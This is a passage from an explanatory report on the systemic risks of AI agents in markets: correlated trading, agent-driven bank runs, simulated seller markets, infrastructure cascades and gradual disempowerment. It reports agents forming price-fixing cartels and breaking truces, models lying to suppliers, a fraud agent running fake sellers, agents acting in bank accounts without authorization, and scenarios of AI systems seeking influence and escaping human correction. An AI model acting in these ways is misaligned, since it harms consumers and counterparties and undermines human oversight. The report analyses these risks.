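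Kohli estimated this effective number for AI agents that give investment advice. In September 2026, one provider had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use, so two random users had a 66% chance of relying on the same provider. Different providers' models also tend to agree, with a correlation of about 0.48 in earlier research. Kohli assumed that 40% of the variation in agents' views comes from the client's own circumstances. On these figures, millions of agents amount to about 2.0 independent investors. If the market were split evenly among a great many providers, the agents would still amount to only 3.5.

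A monoculture can arise without anyone being careless, because each firm has a good reason to choose the most accurate model. Kohli cites a result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared algorithm can leave everyone worse off even if it is more accurate than each alternative it replaces.

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), raised the same worry in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), a speech in Milan on 16 November. Traders who use a few models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways, and a shared flaw or a manipulated input could then disrupt whole markets. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Barr said generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading.

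Some evidence points the other way. Another Fed governor, Cook (2026), in *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System*, described laboratory-style experiments by the Fed economists Hansen and Lee on herding, where investors follow the crowd against their own information. AI agents made more rational decisions than people and relied more on the data, which Cook thought might lead to fewer price bubbles. That is encouraging about imitation, but monoculture could still be a problem, because agents that study the data independently can all make the same mistake if they use the same model.

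### One kind of adviser for millions of clients

A shared model and a price loop are easy to confuse because both end with everyone selling. Kohli's simulation, which separates them, contains shares in 20 large US companies, cash and a population of clients, each with an agent. Once a day, the agent predicts which shares will do well, chooses a portfolio, checks the risk and trades. Kohli built the background price movements from 8,312 days of real returns between 1990 and 2022, and based the number of providers, their similarity and the clients' trading habits on published data.

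The risk check creates the loop. Half of the agents reduce their shareholdings when volatility rises above a target, and three in ten halve their shareholdings once their client has lost more than 15%. Clients also consult their agents more often after a big price move, so more agents trade on those days.

The main measure is the size of the agent-caused fall that only one five-day period in a hundred exceeds. It was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. These falls were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with a traditional automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client once a month. In ordinary weeks the agents had almost no visible effect. Yearly volatility was 19.5% without them and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market.

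Kohli also replayed real crises with agents in charge of 10% of the market. The danger is mostly in fast crashes. The agents deepened the sudden crash of 2020 by 8.6 percentage points, but they made the lowest point of the long 2008 decline 1.5 points shallower, because they had sold early and were buying again before the market hit bottom.

In the simulation, these market-wide falls were about the same or slightly smaller when all agents used a single model provider than when their views were fully independent. An agent's view is mostly about which shares to prefer, so it sells one and buys another, and the market as a whole hardly moves. Shared views create a different kind of fragility, in which many agents crowd into and out of the same few shares. A market-wide fall requires agents to sell everything at once, and in this model the risk checks make them do so.

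Concentration did matter when a provider was compromised. Kohli fed one provider's agents five days of falsely pessimistic views. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of the agents, and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. Having ten providers gave no protection if the false information reached all of them.

The remedies fit this pattern. The table shows how each changed the measure of bad weeks, with agents managing 5% of the market.

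| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% |
| Views tailored more closely to each client | up to +6% |
| Random noise added to each agent's views | up to +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on agents' trading once it exceeds 20% of normal volume | −35% |
| Different settings for each agent's risk check | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients. The cap (a circuit breaker that applies only to agents) took effect on about 15% of days when used alone but on 0.7% of days in the combination, because the other two measures had already removed most of the sudden selling. The best single remedy for agents that react to volatility was varying the settings, since they all see the same volatility and slower trading can't change that. For agents that react to losses, slower trading worked best, because spreading a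 sale over several days causes smaller losses for others.

A cap on all agents' trading requires someone to know the total, which is the problem the seaside town had with its refundable bookings. No adviser wants to hand its clients' trades to a rival or a regulator. In Kohli's solution, each firm adds up its own clients' trades, and a cryptographic method combines the sums so that the regulator receives only the grand total. The method also adds enough random noise to hide whether any one client is included. The noise matters less as the number of clients grows, because trades that move together add up while the noise needed to hide one person stays the same size. With ten million clients, a breaker using the noisy total worked as well as one using exact figures, and each reduced the bad-week falls by 41% in this set of runs. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, noise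 falsely set off the breaker on an extra 23% of days, and the reduction was only 24%.

The same totals can also help predict bad weeks. Kohli built an index that combines the swings in agents' total trading with market volatility and the effect of sales on prices. In 80 simulated economies set aside for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation in later bad weeks. The share of the market that agents managed explained 23%, and the concentration of providers explained none.

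Kohli's case for varying the rules is persuasive but limited, and I don't think it shows that diversity among models is useless against a crash.

 

In the simulation, the rule that decides when to sell is separate from the language model that forms the views. A real agent might use the same language model for both, in which case agents that share a model would also sell together. The simulated agents follow simple formulas and face no rival traders who might buy cheaply from them or sell ahead of them. The simulation moves in daily steps, so it can't reproduce events like the 13 minutes in May 2010 when buyers vanished. Its result that loops burn out depends on the square-root rule for prices. When Kohli made prices fall in proportion to sales and gave every agent a risk check, the bad-week fall rose from 3.1% to 10.5% as the agents' share of the market went from 5% to 20%.

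### Could agents start a bank run?

Depositors can start a bank run just because they expect other depositors to withdraw their money, even if no price has fallen. Diamond and Dybvig explain why in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983), and a simplified example shows how it works.

A hundred people each deposit $100 in a bank. It keeps $2,000 in cash for the 20 who will need their money soon and lends out the other $8,000, which will bring in $8,800 next year. If it has to sell loans in a hurry, it gets only 70 cents on the dollar. If only those 20 withdraw, the other 80 earn interest. If 14 more people withdraw, the bank has to sell $2,000 of loans to raise $1,400, and the remaining loans will bring in $6,600, exactly enough to repay the 66 who stayed. If one more person withdraws, those who stay lose money. If everyone withdraws, the bank can raise $7,600, so the first 76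 in the queue get everything and the last 24 get nothing.

It therefore makes sense for depositors to do whatever they expect the others to do, whether that is staying or running. Either expectation comes true if enough depositors share it, even though nothing about the loans has changed. Deposit insurance removes the reason to run, because an insured depositor gets paid whatever the others do.

Agents could change this by acting sooner and more alike. Human depositors act on different hunches, so they leave gradually, and some never leave. Agents with the same model and the same news would probably reach the same conclusion about what everyone else will do, so they might all stay through a scare that would have alarmed people, or all leave in the same minute.

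Bank runs can already happen very fast without AI agents. At Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology start-ups, customers withdrew about $42 billion on 9 March 2023, roughly a quarter of all deposits. They were trying to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, when regulators closed the bank. Most of their money was above the deposit insurance limit, and they communicated through shared investors, group chats and social media. AI agents would not have needed to communicate to withdraw their money together.

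Barr warned in his speech that agents might move deposits automatically when they detect signs of strain at a bank or just a better interest rate elsewhere. Runs could then unfold in minutes, leaving banks and regulators little time to respond, according to Charles's summary in *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* (2026). Large banks had already found agents trying to act in retail accounts without proof that the customer had authorized them. The economist Simon Johnson predicted even faster runs at a US House hearing, saying they would take "seconds, not minutes", according to Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs*.

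The phrase "agentic bank run" also refers to a slower process. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, used it in *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* (September 2026) to describe agents moving idle cash from current accounts, which pay 0.1% on average in the US, to accounts that pay 3.3% to 5.0%. Three large US banks hold about $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026). Paying even 3.3% on all of it would cost them about $53 billion a year. Slok worries that banks would lose the cheap money that funds their lending. But Beliūnas (2026) points out in *The Agentic Bank Run is coming for banking's cheapest money* that most of this cash would only move to another account within the banking system, so it threatens banks' profits long before their deposits. Such a drain could weaken a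 bank enough to start a run, but it is not itself a run, because a depositor gains nothing by being first.

In *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (*American Banker*, 1 October 2026), Crosman replied to Slok and argued that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia would keep agents from moving everyone's deposits any time soon. The hurdles grew later that month, when the largest US banks restricted agents' access to customer accounts and JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, cited the danger of thousands of "rogue agents" (*Banks are closing the door to AI agents*, International Business Times, 2026). Consumer agents such as Muse and Dots still ask for approval before each purchase.

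Inertia is the weaker part of the reply because it depends on moving money being a nuisance, and an agent removes the nuisance. Mukherjee (2026) argues in *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money* that banks can no longer count on it. A run also doesn't require every depositor to withdraw. In the example above, withdrawals by 15 of the 80 people who didn't need their money were enough to put the rest at risk, and at Silicon Valley Bank a fairly small number of companies held most of the money. A few thousand corporate treasurers with agents would matter more than millions of households whose savings are insured.

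Crosman's experts look right about timing for now, since agents can't start a bank run without access to accounts. Agents might even make some runs less likely. A company's agent could spread the company's cash over enough banks to keep each deposit under the insurance limit, which is tedious for a person to do. The company would then have no reason to join a run.

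## What happens when language-model agents are left to run a market?

Kohli's simulated investors followed simple formulas, so they can't show what language models would do if they set prices and chose sellers. Since 2025 several groups have tested this in small artificial markets. In some, nearly all the sellers went bankrupt, and in others the sellers formed cartels.

### Five firms with the same product

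The clearest collapse happened in a Princeton simulation described in *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026). One language model runs five competing firms, which each start with $500 and sell an identical good for 365 simulated days. Every day, each firm sees some of its rivals' prices from the day before, its own cash and stock, and its last three days of trading. It then sets a price and decides how many units to buy at $1 each.

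About 30 scripted buyers turn up each day. Each looks at a few randomly chosen firms and buys from the cheapest. A firm also pays $2 a day in overheads and a 5% tax on its cash. If its cash drops below zero, it leaves the market for good.

When buyers compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those run by GPT 5.4 went bankrupt, while none of those run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. The Gemini and GPT firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost. The survivors then had the market to themselves, and prices ended at about three and a half times cost. The Sonnet firms settled on a price of $1.94 and kept it.

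Karten and colleagues ran each setting only three times, so the percentages represent 13, 10 and 0 firms out of 15. The outcomes of firms in the same run are also linked, which makes this closer to three observations than to fifteen. Even if half of all Sonnet markets collapsed, all three runs would survive by chance one time in eight. All three makers have also released newer models since.

Without the tax on cash, a firm that sold nothing could pay its overheads for 250 days, but with the tax it goes bankrupt on day 51. The tax also keeps successful firms from building large reserves. At Sonnet's price of $1.94 and with an equal share of the buyers, a firm earns about $3.64 a day before tax, so its cash levels off at around $73. If its customers then left, it would last three weeks. The market that survived was therefore fragile too, and a lower tax might have saved some of the others.

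### Why more comparison made collapse likelier

In this market, buyers who compared more prices were more likely to bankrupt the sellers. Simple counting explains most of this effect. The table shows each firm's share of the customers when all five firms charge different prices and none runs out of stock.

| Firm | Buyers see one price | Buyers compare three | Buyers compare all five |
|---|---|---|---|
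| Cheapest | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Second cheapest | 20% | 30% | 0% |
| Third cheapest | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Fourth cheapest | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Dearest | 20% | 0% | 0% |

If buyers see only one of the five firms' prices, a firm gains nothing by undercutting. If they compare three, the two most expensive firms sell nothing and have to cut their prices or slowly go broke. If they compare all five, the four most expensive firms face the same problem every day, and all five can survive only by charging the same price or taking turns being the cheapest.

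When buyers compare three prices, bankruptcies then form a cascade, because after each one buyers see a larger share of the remaining firms. After the first of the five firms goes bankrupt, the cheapest remaining firm gets 75% of customers, the second cheapest gets 25%, and the other two get none. After a second bankruptcy, the cheapest firm gets every customer. When buyers see only one price, the first bankruptcy instead raises each survivor's share from a fifth to a quarter.

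Karten and colleagues compare the collapse to the 2010 Flash Crash, but their firms cut prices to win customers, whereas traders in the Flash Crash sold to get rid of assets they feared holding.

The experiments also tested a remedy that consists only of instructions. A "Stabilizing Firm" is told never to sell below cost including overheads, not to match rivals' price cuts, and to buy stock cautiously. It also reviews its own best past days before it decides. When buyers compared three firms and all five sellers had these instructions, only one of 15 Gemini firms failed. When only three of the five sellers were stabilizers, at least 13 of 15 firms failed with both Gemini and GPT, and for GPT this was no better than having no stabilizers. When buyers compared all five firms, at least ten of 15 failed with every model, even if all the sellers were stabilizers.

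The last result can occur even though the firms were instructed not to price below cost. A firm that obeys can still lose every customer to a rival that charges a cent less. With no sales, it can't cover its overheads and tax, and it goes out of business.

### One crook, nine sellers

The second market in *Agent Bazaar* is about fraud. Twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds, and this time language models play both sides. A seller knows a car's true quality and writes the advertisement. A buyer sees up to five advertisements, with prices and each seller's reputation, which is the share of its last ten reviews that were good.

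One dishonest agent controls several of the sellers, and computer scientists call this use of many fake identities a Sybil attack. The agent advertises poor cars as better ones and writes each advertisement in a different style so that they don't look related. A poor car is worth $5,000 to a buyer, so a buyer who pays $45,000 for one advertised as mint loses $40,000. When a fake seller's reputation falls below 0.3, the agent replaces it with a new one whose reputation starts at 0.8.

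With three fake sellers, the crook took less than 5% of all revenue. With nine, it took 10% to 17%, depending on which model did the buying. That is a fairly good result for the buyers, since three-quarters of the sellers were fake. The greater harm may have been lost trade, because buyers made about ten bids a round with three fake sellers and six with nine. The economist George Akerlof described how buyers who can't judge quality become wary of all sellers, so that honest sellers lose business too.

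Buyers did not use sellers' reputations consistently, even though honest sellers kept nearly perfect scores while fake sellers' scores fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Instructing buyers to check each price against the claimed quality and the seller's reputation cut the fraudster's share of revenue by about 30% when half the sellers were fake. Buyers' losses, which had been large, fell to almost nothing.

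### A small model trained to hold its price

Because instructions failed in the harder markets, Karten and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3.5 9B, a model small enough to run on a single good graphics card. The model played many short markets, and after each round the training made the choices that had led to good outcomes more likely. As the model improved, they gave it fewer cooperative rivals.

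The share of firms that survived rose from 21% to 87% during training, and the price settled near $2. Survival among untrained rivals also rose, from 0% to 68%, because the trained firms no longer dragged the price down. In the car market, the trained buyer recognized 92% of the false sellers, up from 88%.

The small model ranked first of 20 on the researchers' overall "economic alignment" score, with 0.79 compared with 0.60 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.38 for GPT 5.4. Size made little difference among the others. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.57, and one with 405 billion scored 0.18.

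The ranking favours the trained model, which learned in the same kind of market that the test uses. Its practice markets lasted 32 days, compared with 365 in the main experiment, and its opponents were copies of a model that never adapted. The score is also flawed, because a quarter of it is the agents' profit and no part of it measures what buyers pay. Sellers that all kept their prices at twice the cost would do well on it, even though their failure to undercut each other might be a sign of collusion.

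### Buyers that take the first offer

The scripted buyers in the price market never miss a bargain among the prices they see, but real buying agents may be much less careful. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, October 2025), a project led by Microsoft, tested language models as buyers in a simulated town with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent searches for restaurants or building contractors, asks them questions, collects offers and pays for one.

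The score for each purchase is its value to the customer minus the price, and the value is zero unless the purchase meets every requirement. Suppose a customer wants tacos and outdoor seating and values the meal at $40. If the agent pays $18 at a place that has both, the customer gains $22. If the place has no outdoor seating, the customer loses $18.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash brought customers' total gain close to the maximum when they were given the three best matches. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results did not help. When the list grew from three businesses to a hundred, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

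The agents also tended to accept the first offer. Depending on the model and the market, the first offer won 60% to 100% of the time, and the third almost never did. Bansal and colleagues estimated that answering first gave a ten- to thirtyfold advantage. In the seaside town, a hotel would then gain more from a faster server than from better rooms or lower prices.

Buyers like these would have changed the outcome in *Agent Bazaar*. If each buyer took the first offer and every firm was equally likely to be first, each firm's share would be 20%, as in the first column of the table. Undercutting would win no customers, so the price war would probably never start, but nothing would keep prices low either. However, Bansal and colleagues tested models from 2025, and neither their buyers nor their businesses could learn from one purchase to the next. If they could learn, a business that kept losing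 sales by answering late would presumably answer faster.

### Cartels at the vending machines

In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs, competing agents each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year and can talk to one another. Each agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its spot. It finds suppliers, haggles by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Agents may trade or cooperate, but each gets its own score. In the instructions for *Vending-Bench 2*, on which the Arena builds, Andon Labs tells an agent that it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance".

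Many agents fixed prices. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that its successor, Opus 4.8, still joined cartels, though less often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start collusion in the Arena, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

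The cartels were not very stable. In one game, three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026). This reduced its 65-cent margin by one cent and could win it most of the customers. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its games, compared with two for GPT and one for the Chinese model Kimi. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could break US antitrust law, but later moved towards it anyway.

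In September 2026 Andon Labs reported, in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, that Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, but none of the three newer models colluded in four games against one another. Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times. All three still lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5, for example, told a new supplier that its previous one had charged about a fifth less than it really had.

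The three sellers ended with less money on average when they competed in the Arena than when they ran alone, but competition did not ruin them. GPT-6 Sol's average fell from $14,428 to $10,530, Opus 5.5's from $9,235 to $8,094, and Grok 4.7's from $10,537 to $7,930. Even Grok 4.7 averaged almost sixteen times its starting money.

### Why ruin in one market and collusion in another?

Language models can collude without communicating, as Lee (2026) found in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, where four language models set prices for 200 periods. Markets of Claude or Gemini sellers reached 72% to 79% of the extra profit that a monopolist would earn, and DeepSeek sellers reached 24%. GPT sellers captured none of it, because their prices drifted above the monopolist's. Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of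 the same models, while those that included Claude were less collusive. The model that led prices upwards collected the least of the extra profit.

Lee concludes that the outcome depends on the model, as do Karten and colleagues, but their combined results suggest that the market matters at least as much. Gemini sellers kept prices high in Lee's market and went bankrupt most often in *Agent Bazaar*. The two studies may have used different versions of Gemini, since Lee used each provider's cheapest model, but their markets also had different rules.

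| | *Agent Bazaar* | Lee | Vending-Bench Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | 5 | 4 | 3 in the games above |
| Length | 365 days | 200 periods | One year |
| Can sellers exchange messages? | No | No | Yes |
| Effect of a slightly lower price | Can win most or all customers | Wins a few more customers | Depends also on season, weather and day |
| Outcome | Bankruptcy with two models of three | Collusion with some models | Cartels, often broken |

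Economists have a standard way to work out when sellers can keep prices high. Suppose *N* sellers split a monopoly profit equally. One that undercuts the rest takes the whole profit for a day, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. If *δ* is the weight a seller gives to tomorrow compared with today, sticking to the high price pays when

*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*N*

For three sellers *δ* must be at least 0.67, and for five at least 0.80. Collusion is harder with more sellers because each earns a smaller share of the profit by colluding and gains more by undercutting the others. But in a market that lasts a year, sellers should value tomorrow's profit nearly as much as today's, so under the formula either three or five sellers could keep prices high. The number of sellers and the length of play can't explain the difference on their own.

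The amount of business a one-cent price cut wins probably explains more. In Lee's market, the cheapest seller gets somewhat more business, and a seller that keeps its price up loses only a little while it waits for the others to follow. In *Agent Bazaar*, it may lose all its business that day. A firm close to bankruptcy also has little reason to care about next month, which lowers its *δ* just when restraint is most needed.

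Memory matters too, because a threat to retaliate against undercutting works only if sellers can tell who did it. Vending-Bench agents keep notes and can write to one another, whereas the firms in *Agent Bazaar* see three days of their own history and the previous day's prices. In at least one setting, instructions cut the number of Gemini firms that failed from 13 to one. Instructions are also the easiest of these conditions to change, but telling agents to put profit above everything else encourages both undercutting and collusion.

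### From toy markets to real ones

The table of customer shares applies to any seller, human or program, of identical goods whose customers all pick the lowest price they see. The bankruptcy rates are less general because they depend on a steep tax on cash, one identical product, and a rule that nobody replaces a failed firm. In most real markets, a survivor charging three and a half times its cost would attract new competitors.

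Karten and colleagues expect the real-world complexity they left out, including differences between goods and correlated demand, to make the failures worse. They are probably wrong about differences between goods, which usually soften a price war. A hotel with a better beach, for example, keeps some of its guests when the one next door cuts its price by a dollar. Correlated demand may make the failures worse, as they expect, because a slump that hits every seller would drain all their reserves at once.

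Firms that depend on one another can fail without a price war. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) simulated a supply chain of small agent-run businesses, which often went bankrupt through ordinary coordination failures. Losses also changed which tools the agents chose, and some of those tools were harmful or illegal. A market of failing agents might therefore produce more fraud, which a simulation that deletes bankrupt firms could not show.

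Success in a simulation may not carry over to real customers either. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents start real businesses with real money. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses, with $1,000 per business, for 77 hours from 30 November 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money, and that Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. These results differ greatly from those of the vending machines, where the simulated customers keep coming, though few human start-ups earn a profit in three days.

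Simulations of financial markets also lack human traders. *Agent Bazaar* has none, and language models are poor substitutes for them. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that markets of language models did not reliably produce the large price bubbles that human traders create in the laboratory. A market with only agents could therefore look calmer than one in which agents and people trade together.

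The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is studying language-model agents in financial markets with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* puts language models in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market and compares them with managers that follow fixed rules. It aims to find out what makes the models buy and sell alike, and whether stress makes this worse. Breeden said the work could also explore whether agents' goals should include public ones, such as a stable market. The partners plan to publish a report, but BIS still listed the project as ongoing in June 2026, and no results appear to have come out since.

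## Could such a failure become a catastrophe?

The worst outcomes in the artificial markets were bankruptcies, fraud and price-fixing, and real economies regularly survive all three. Whether a failure among agents could do far more harm depends on the size of the loss, how far the damage spreads beyond the market, and whether anyone can reverse it.

### Three measures of severity

A failure can be severe by one measure and mild by the others. The Flash Crash of 2010 caused an enormous loss in five minutes, but it didn't cut off anyone's electricity, and most prices had recovered within half an hour. The exchanges also cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from earlier ones, though an investor whose shares had sold at half price still bore the loss.

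Spread refers to what else stops working. The best guide to whether a failure is a catastrophe or a very expensive accident is whether the damage can be reversed. If the seaside town's hotels go bankrupt, guests can stay elsewhere and new owners can reopen the hotels next year. But if the same failure cuts the power to the town's hospital, patients may die, and no compensation can undo that.

Researchers have described three routes from agents to catastrophe, each of which requires several steps. A sequence of steps is less likely than it sounds when told as a story, and one unlikely step makes the whole sequence unlikely. If five steps each have a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance that all five happen is about 3%. If each has a 90% chance, it is about 59%.

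### Into power, cloud and payment systems

A failure among agents could black out a city only if the power grid depended on the agents and the failure reached the grid before its operators could disconnect it from them. The grid would also have to stop working without the agents.

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) describes the best-known model of such mutual dependence. The model has two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station is paired with one computer, and neither works without the other. Each also has to stay connected to the main body of its own network. When some stations fail, their computers stop, which cuts other computers off from the main body. Those computers then stop too, and so do their stations.

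Let *p* be the share of stations left after the first damage, *k* the average number of links that each station or computer has within its own network, and *P* the share still working at the end. If the links are random,

*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))²

The term in brackets is the chance that a station or computer is still connected to the main body of its network. It is squared because each pair needs a connection in both networks. For a single network, it is not squared. The table gives the results for an average of four links.

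| Share removed at the start | Still working in a single network | Still working in two networks that need each other |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

A single network shrinks gradually as the damage increases. The linked pair does almost as well at first, but at 38.6% damage the share still working drops from nearly a third to zero. Its performance at 35% gives little warning of this. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that highly connected hubs, which usually protect a network against random failures, offer less protection here because a hub can depend on a poorly connected partner.

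The model assumes that every component depends on a partner and stops as soon as the partner does. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, replaced this assumption with the physics of power flows, using data on the Polish grid. They removed 5% of the grid's 2,383 nodes at random and varied how many nodes were linked to a communication network. In two of the three versions of their model, more links made the grid safer, because operators could see overloaded lines and reduce demand before the lines failed. More links did harm only in the version where generators stopped as soon as they lost communications.

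Korkali and colleagues call that version extreme, but real grids have come close to it. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) describes how communication switches lost power in the Italian blackout of 2003, and substations then failed because they had lost their control signals. For agents, the crucial design choice is what a power station does when its agent stops responding. The station can keep running if the agent only gives advice, but not if it waits for the agent's instructions.

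Networks can also fail together because they share a supplier. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a defective file to computers that ran its software on Windows. *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update*, by Humphreys, Tang and colleagues, reports that about 8.5 million crashed. These were less than 1% of all Windows devices, but they belonged to airlines, banks, retailers and emergency services. Each computer crashed because it had received the same file, not because another computer had infected it.

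CrowdStrike corrected the file within an hour and a half, but CHDS's *CrowdStrike Outage* notes that applying the fix took longer. The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* explains that some users had to delete the bad file by hand. Six days later, CrowdStrike said that about 97% of its Windows software was running again. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion. The outage was costly and very widespread but mostly reversible.

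A faulty update to a popular model could affect millions of agents in the same way. It would be easier to withdraw than an update that had to be removed from each computer in person, because most agents use a model that runs on the provider's servers. But withdrawing it would not recall the payments, orders and messages that the agents had already sent.

Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* gives the most detailed story of a cascade across several systems, an explicitly fictional disaster in July 2028 that kills hundreds of people. A bug takes down a large internet provider, and its customers' agents rush to rent servers elsewhere. Agents at the other cloud companies mistake the rush for a cyberattack and lock out new customers. Companies switch to their own servers, which drives up electricity demand, and agents at the power utilities impose rolling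 blackouts. Self-driving cars pull over and block ambulances. Meanwhile, small investors' agents try to profit from the chaos until the authorities shut every market.

Parts of the story are plausible. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) warned that a precautionary shutdown at a shared supplier could disrupt several firms at once, much as the cloud companies do in the story. The electricity failure is the least plausible part, because moving work from a cloud company's servers to a firm's own mostly moves the demand for power instead of adding to it. The utilities would also have to let agents cut off whole districts without asking anyone.

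The Bank's report mainly covers damage in the other direction, from energy and telecoms into finance. That direction needs fewer assumptions, because markets depend on electricity but a power station can keep running during a market crash. The last step on this route, in which physical systems stop because agents have failed, is therefore the least plausible. It would become more plausible if utilities and hospitals gave agents control and let their staff forget how to manage without them.

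### Losing influence without a crash

A catastrophe could also happen without a visible breakdown. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a world that hands more and more decisions to machines trained on measurable goals. A police force might reduce reported crime instead of actual crime, and an investment adviser might increase its clients' wealth on paper while they lose real control over it. Each system looks successful by its own measure, but people gradually lose the ability to understand or correct the whole.

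Christiano describes a second, faster failure, in which some AI systems have learned to seek influence for themselves. During a war or a natural disaster, a few of them misbehave. This puts other systems in conditions unlike their training, so they fail too, and the failures cascade as in a chain of bankruptcies. People can't recover because they depend on these systems.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), by Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, describes a "production web" of fully automated companies that trade mostly with one another. Any company that slows down to consult people loses business to the rest. The web keeps growing and eventually uses up resources that people need but machines don't, such as clean water and breathable air. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process because it continues regardless of which agents carry it out. Replacing one company's agent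 with a more considerate one achieves little, because a competitor takes over its share of the work.

The price wars in Karten and colleagues' simulation are a small example of the process Critch describes, since the rules of the hardest market ruined most sellers regardless of which model ran them. But the researchers could easily have changed those simple rules, whereas Critch's process has to survive people's attempts to stop it.

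*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, gives the fullest version of the argument. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. AI could remove the second reason. A government that gets its money from automated companies has less need to please its citizens, as already happens in some states that get theirs from oil. Companies that no longer need workers could then use their wealth to influence the law, which would make it harder for citizens to use the power they still have.

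Such a failure could become a catastrophe only if agents first took over most work and most decisions, institutions then stopped serving people they no longer needed, and people failed to use their votes, property and legal powers to reverse the change while they still could. The first step is already happening to a limited extent. Meta's and OpenAI's shopping agents still need the user's approval before buying, but Breeden told central bankers that having a person involved in every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic".

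The last step is the weakest. Christiano published an objection to it in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), well before Kulveit and colleagues wrote their paper. He argued that if people have AI systems that really work for them, those systems can copy any strategy other machines might use to gain influence, so their owners should keep roughly the share of influence they started with. He similarly argued in reply to Critch that machines that truly served a company's owners would not help build a world that killed those owners. A person with a loyal and very capable adviser could ask whether a policy would leave people powerless.

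Kulveit and colleagues would answer that advice doesn't solve the problem of competition, because every shareholder might know where competition leads and still lose money by being the first to leave it. Property also protects its owners only while a state enforces their rights.

The objection is stronger for some people than for others. People who own shares in automated companies keep an income and some influence, but those who have only their labour to sell lose the bargaining power that came from being able to withhold it, however loyal their personal agents are. A large, lasting loss of influence is therefore more plausible for people without property than for everybody. It would still be severe, because they would need the bargaining power they had lost to reverse the change.

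### Abilities that no single agent has

A group of agents might be able to do dangerous things that none of its members can do alone. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues apply this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025). They define AGI as an AI system that can perform any task people routinely perform. Most safety tests assume that one company would build AGI as a single system and could examine it before release. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that AGI could instead first appear as a "patchwork" of individually less capable agents.

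In one example, an agent hires three others to help produce a financial report. The first collects news and company filings, the second extracts the figures, and the third runs calculations. The hiring agent then writes the summary. None of them could have produced the report alone. Agents in a market could likewise buy whatever skills they lack. This also makes economic sense, because a cheap specialist is often good enough and the best general model costs more than most tasks are worth.

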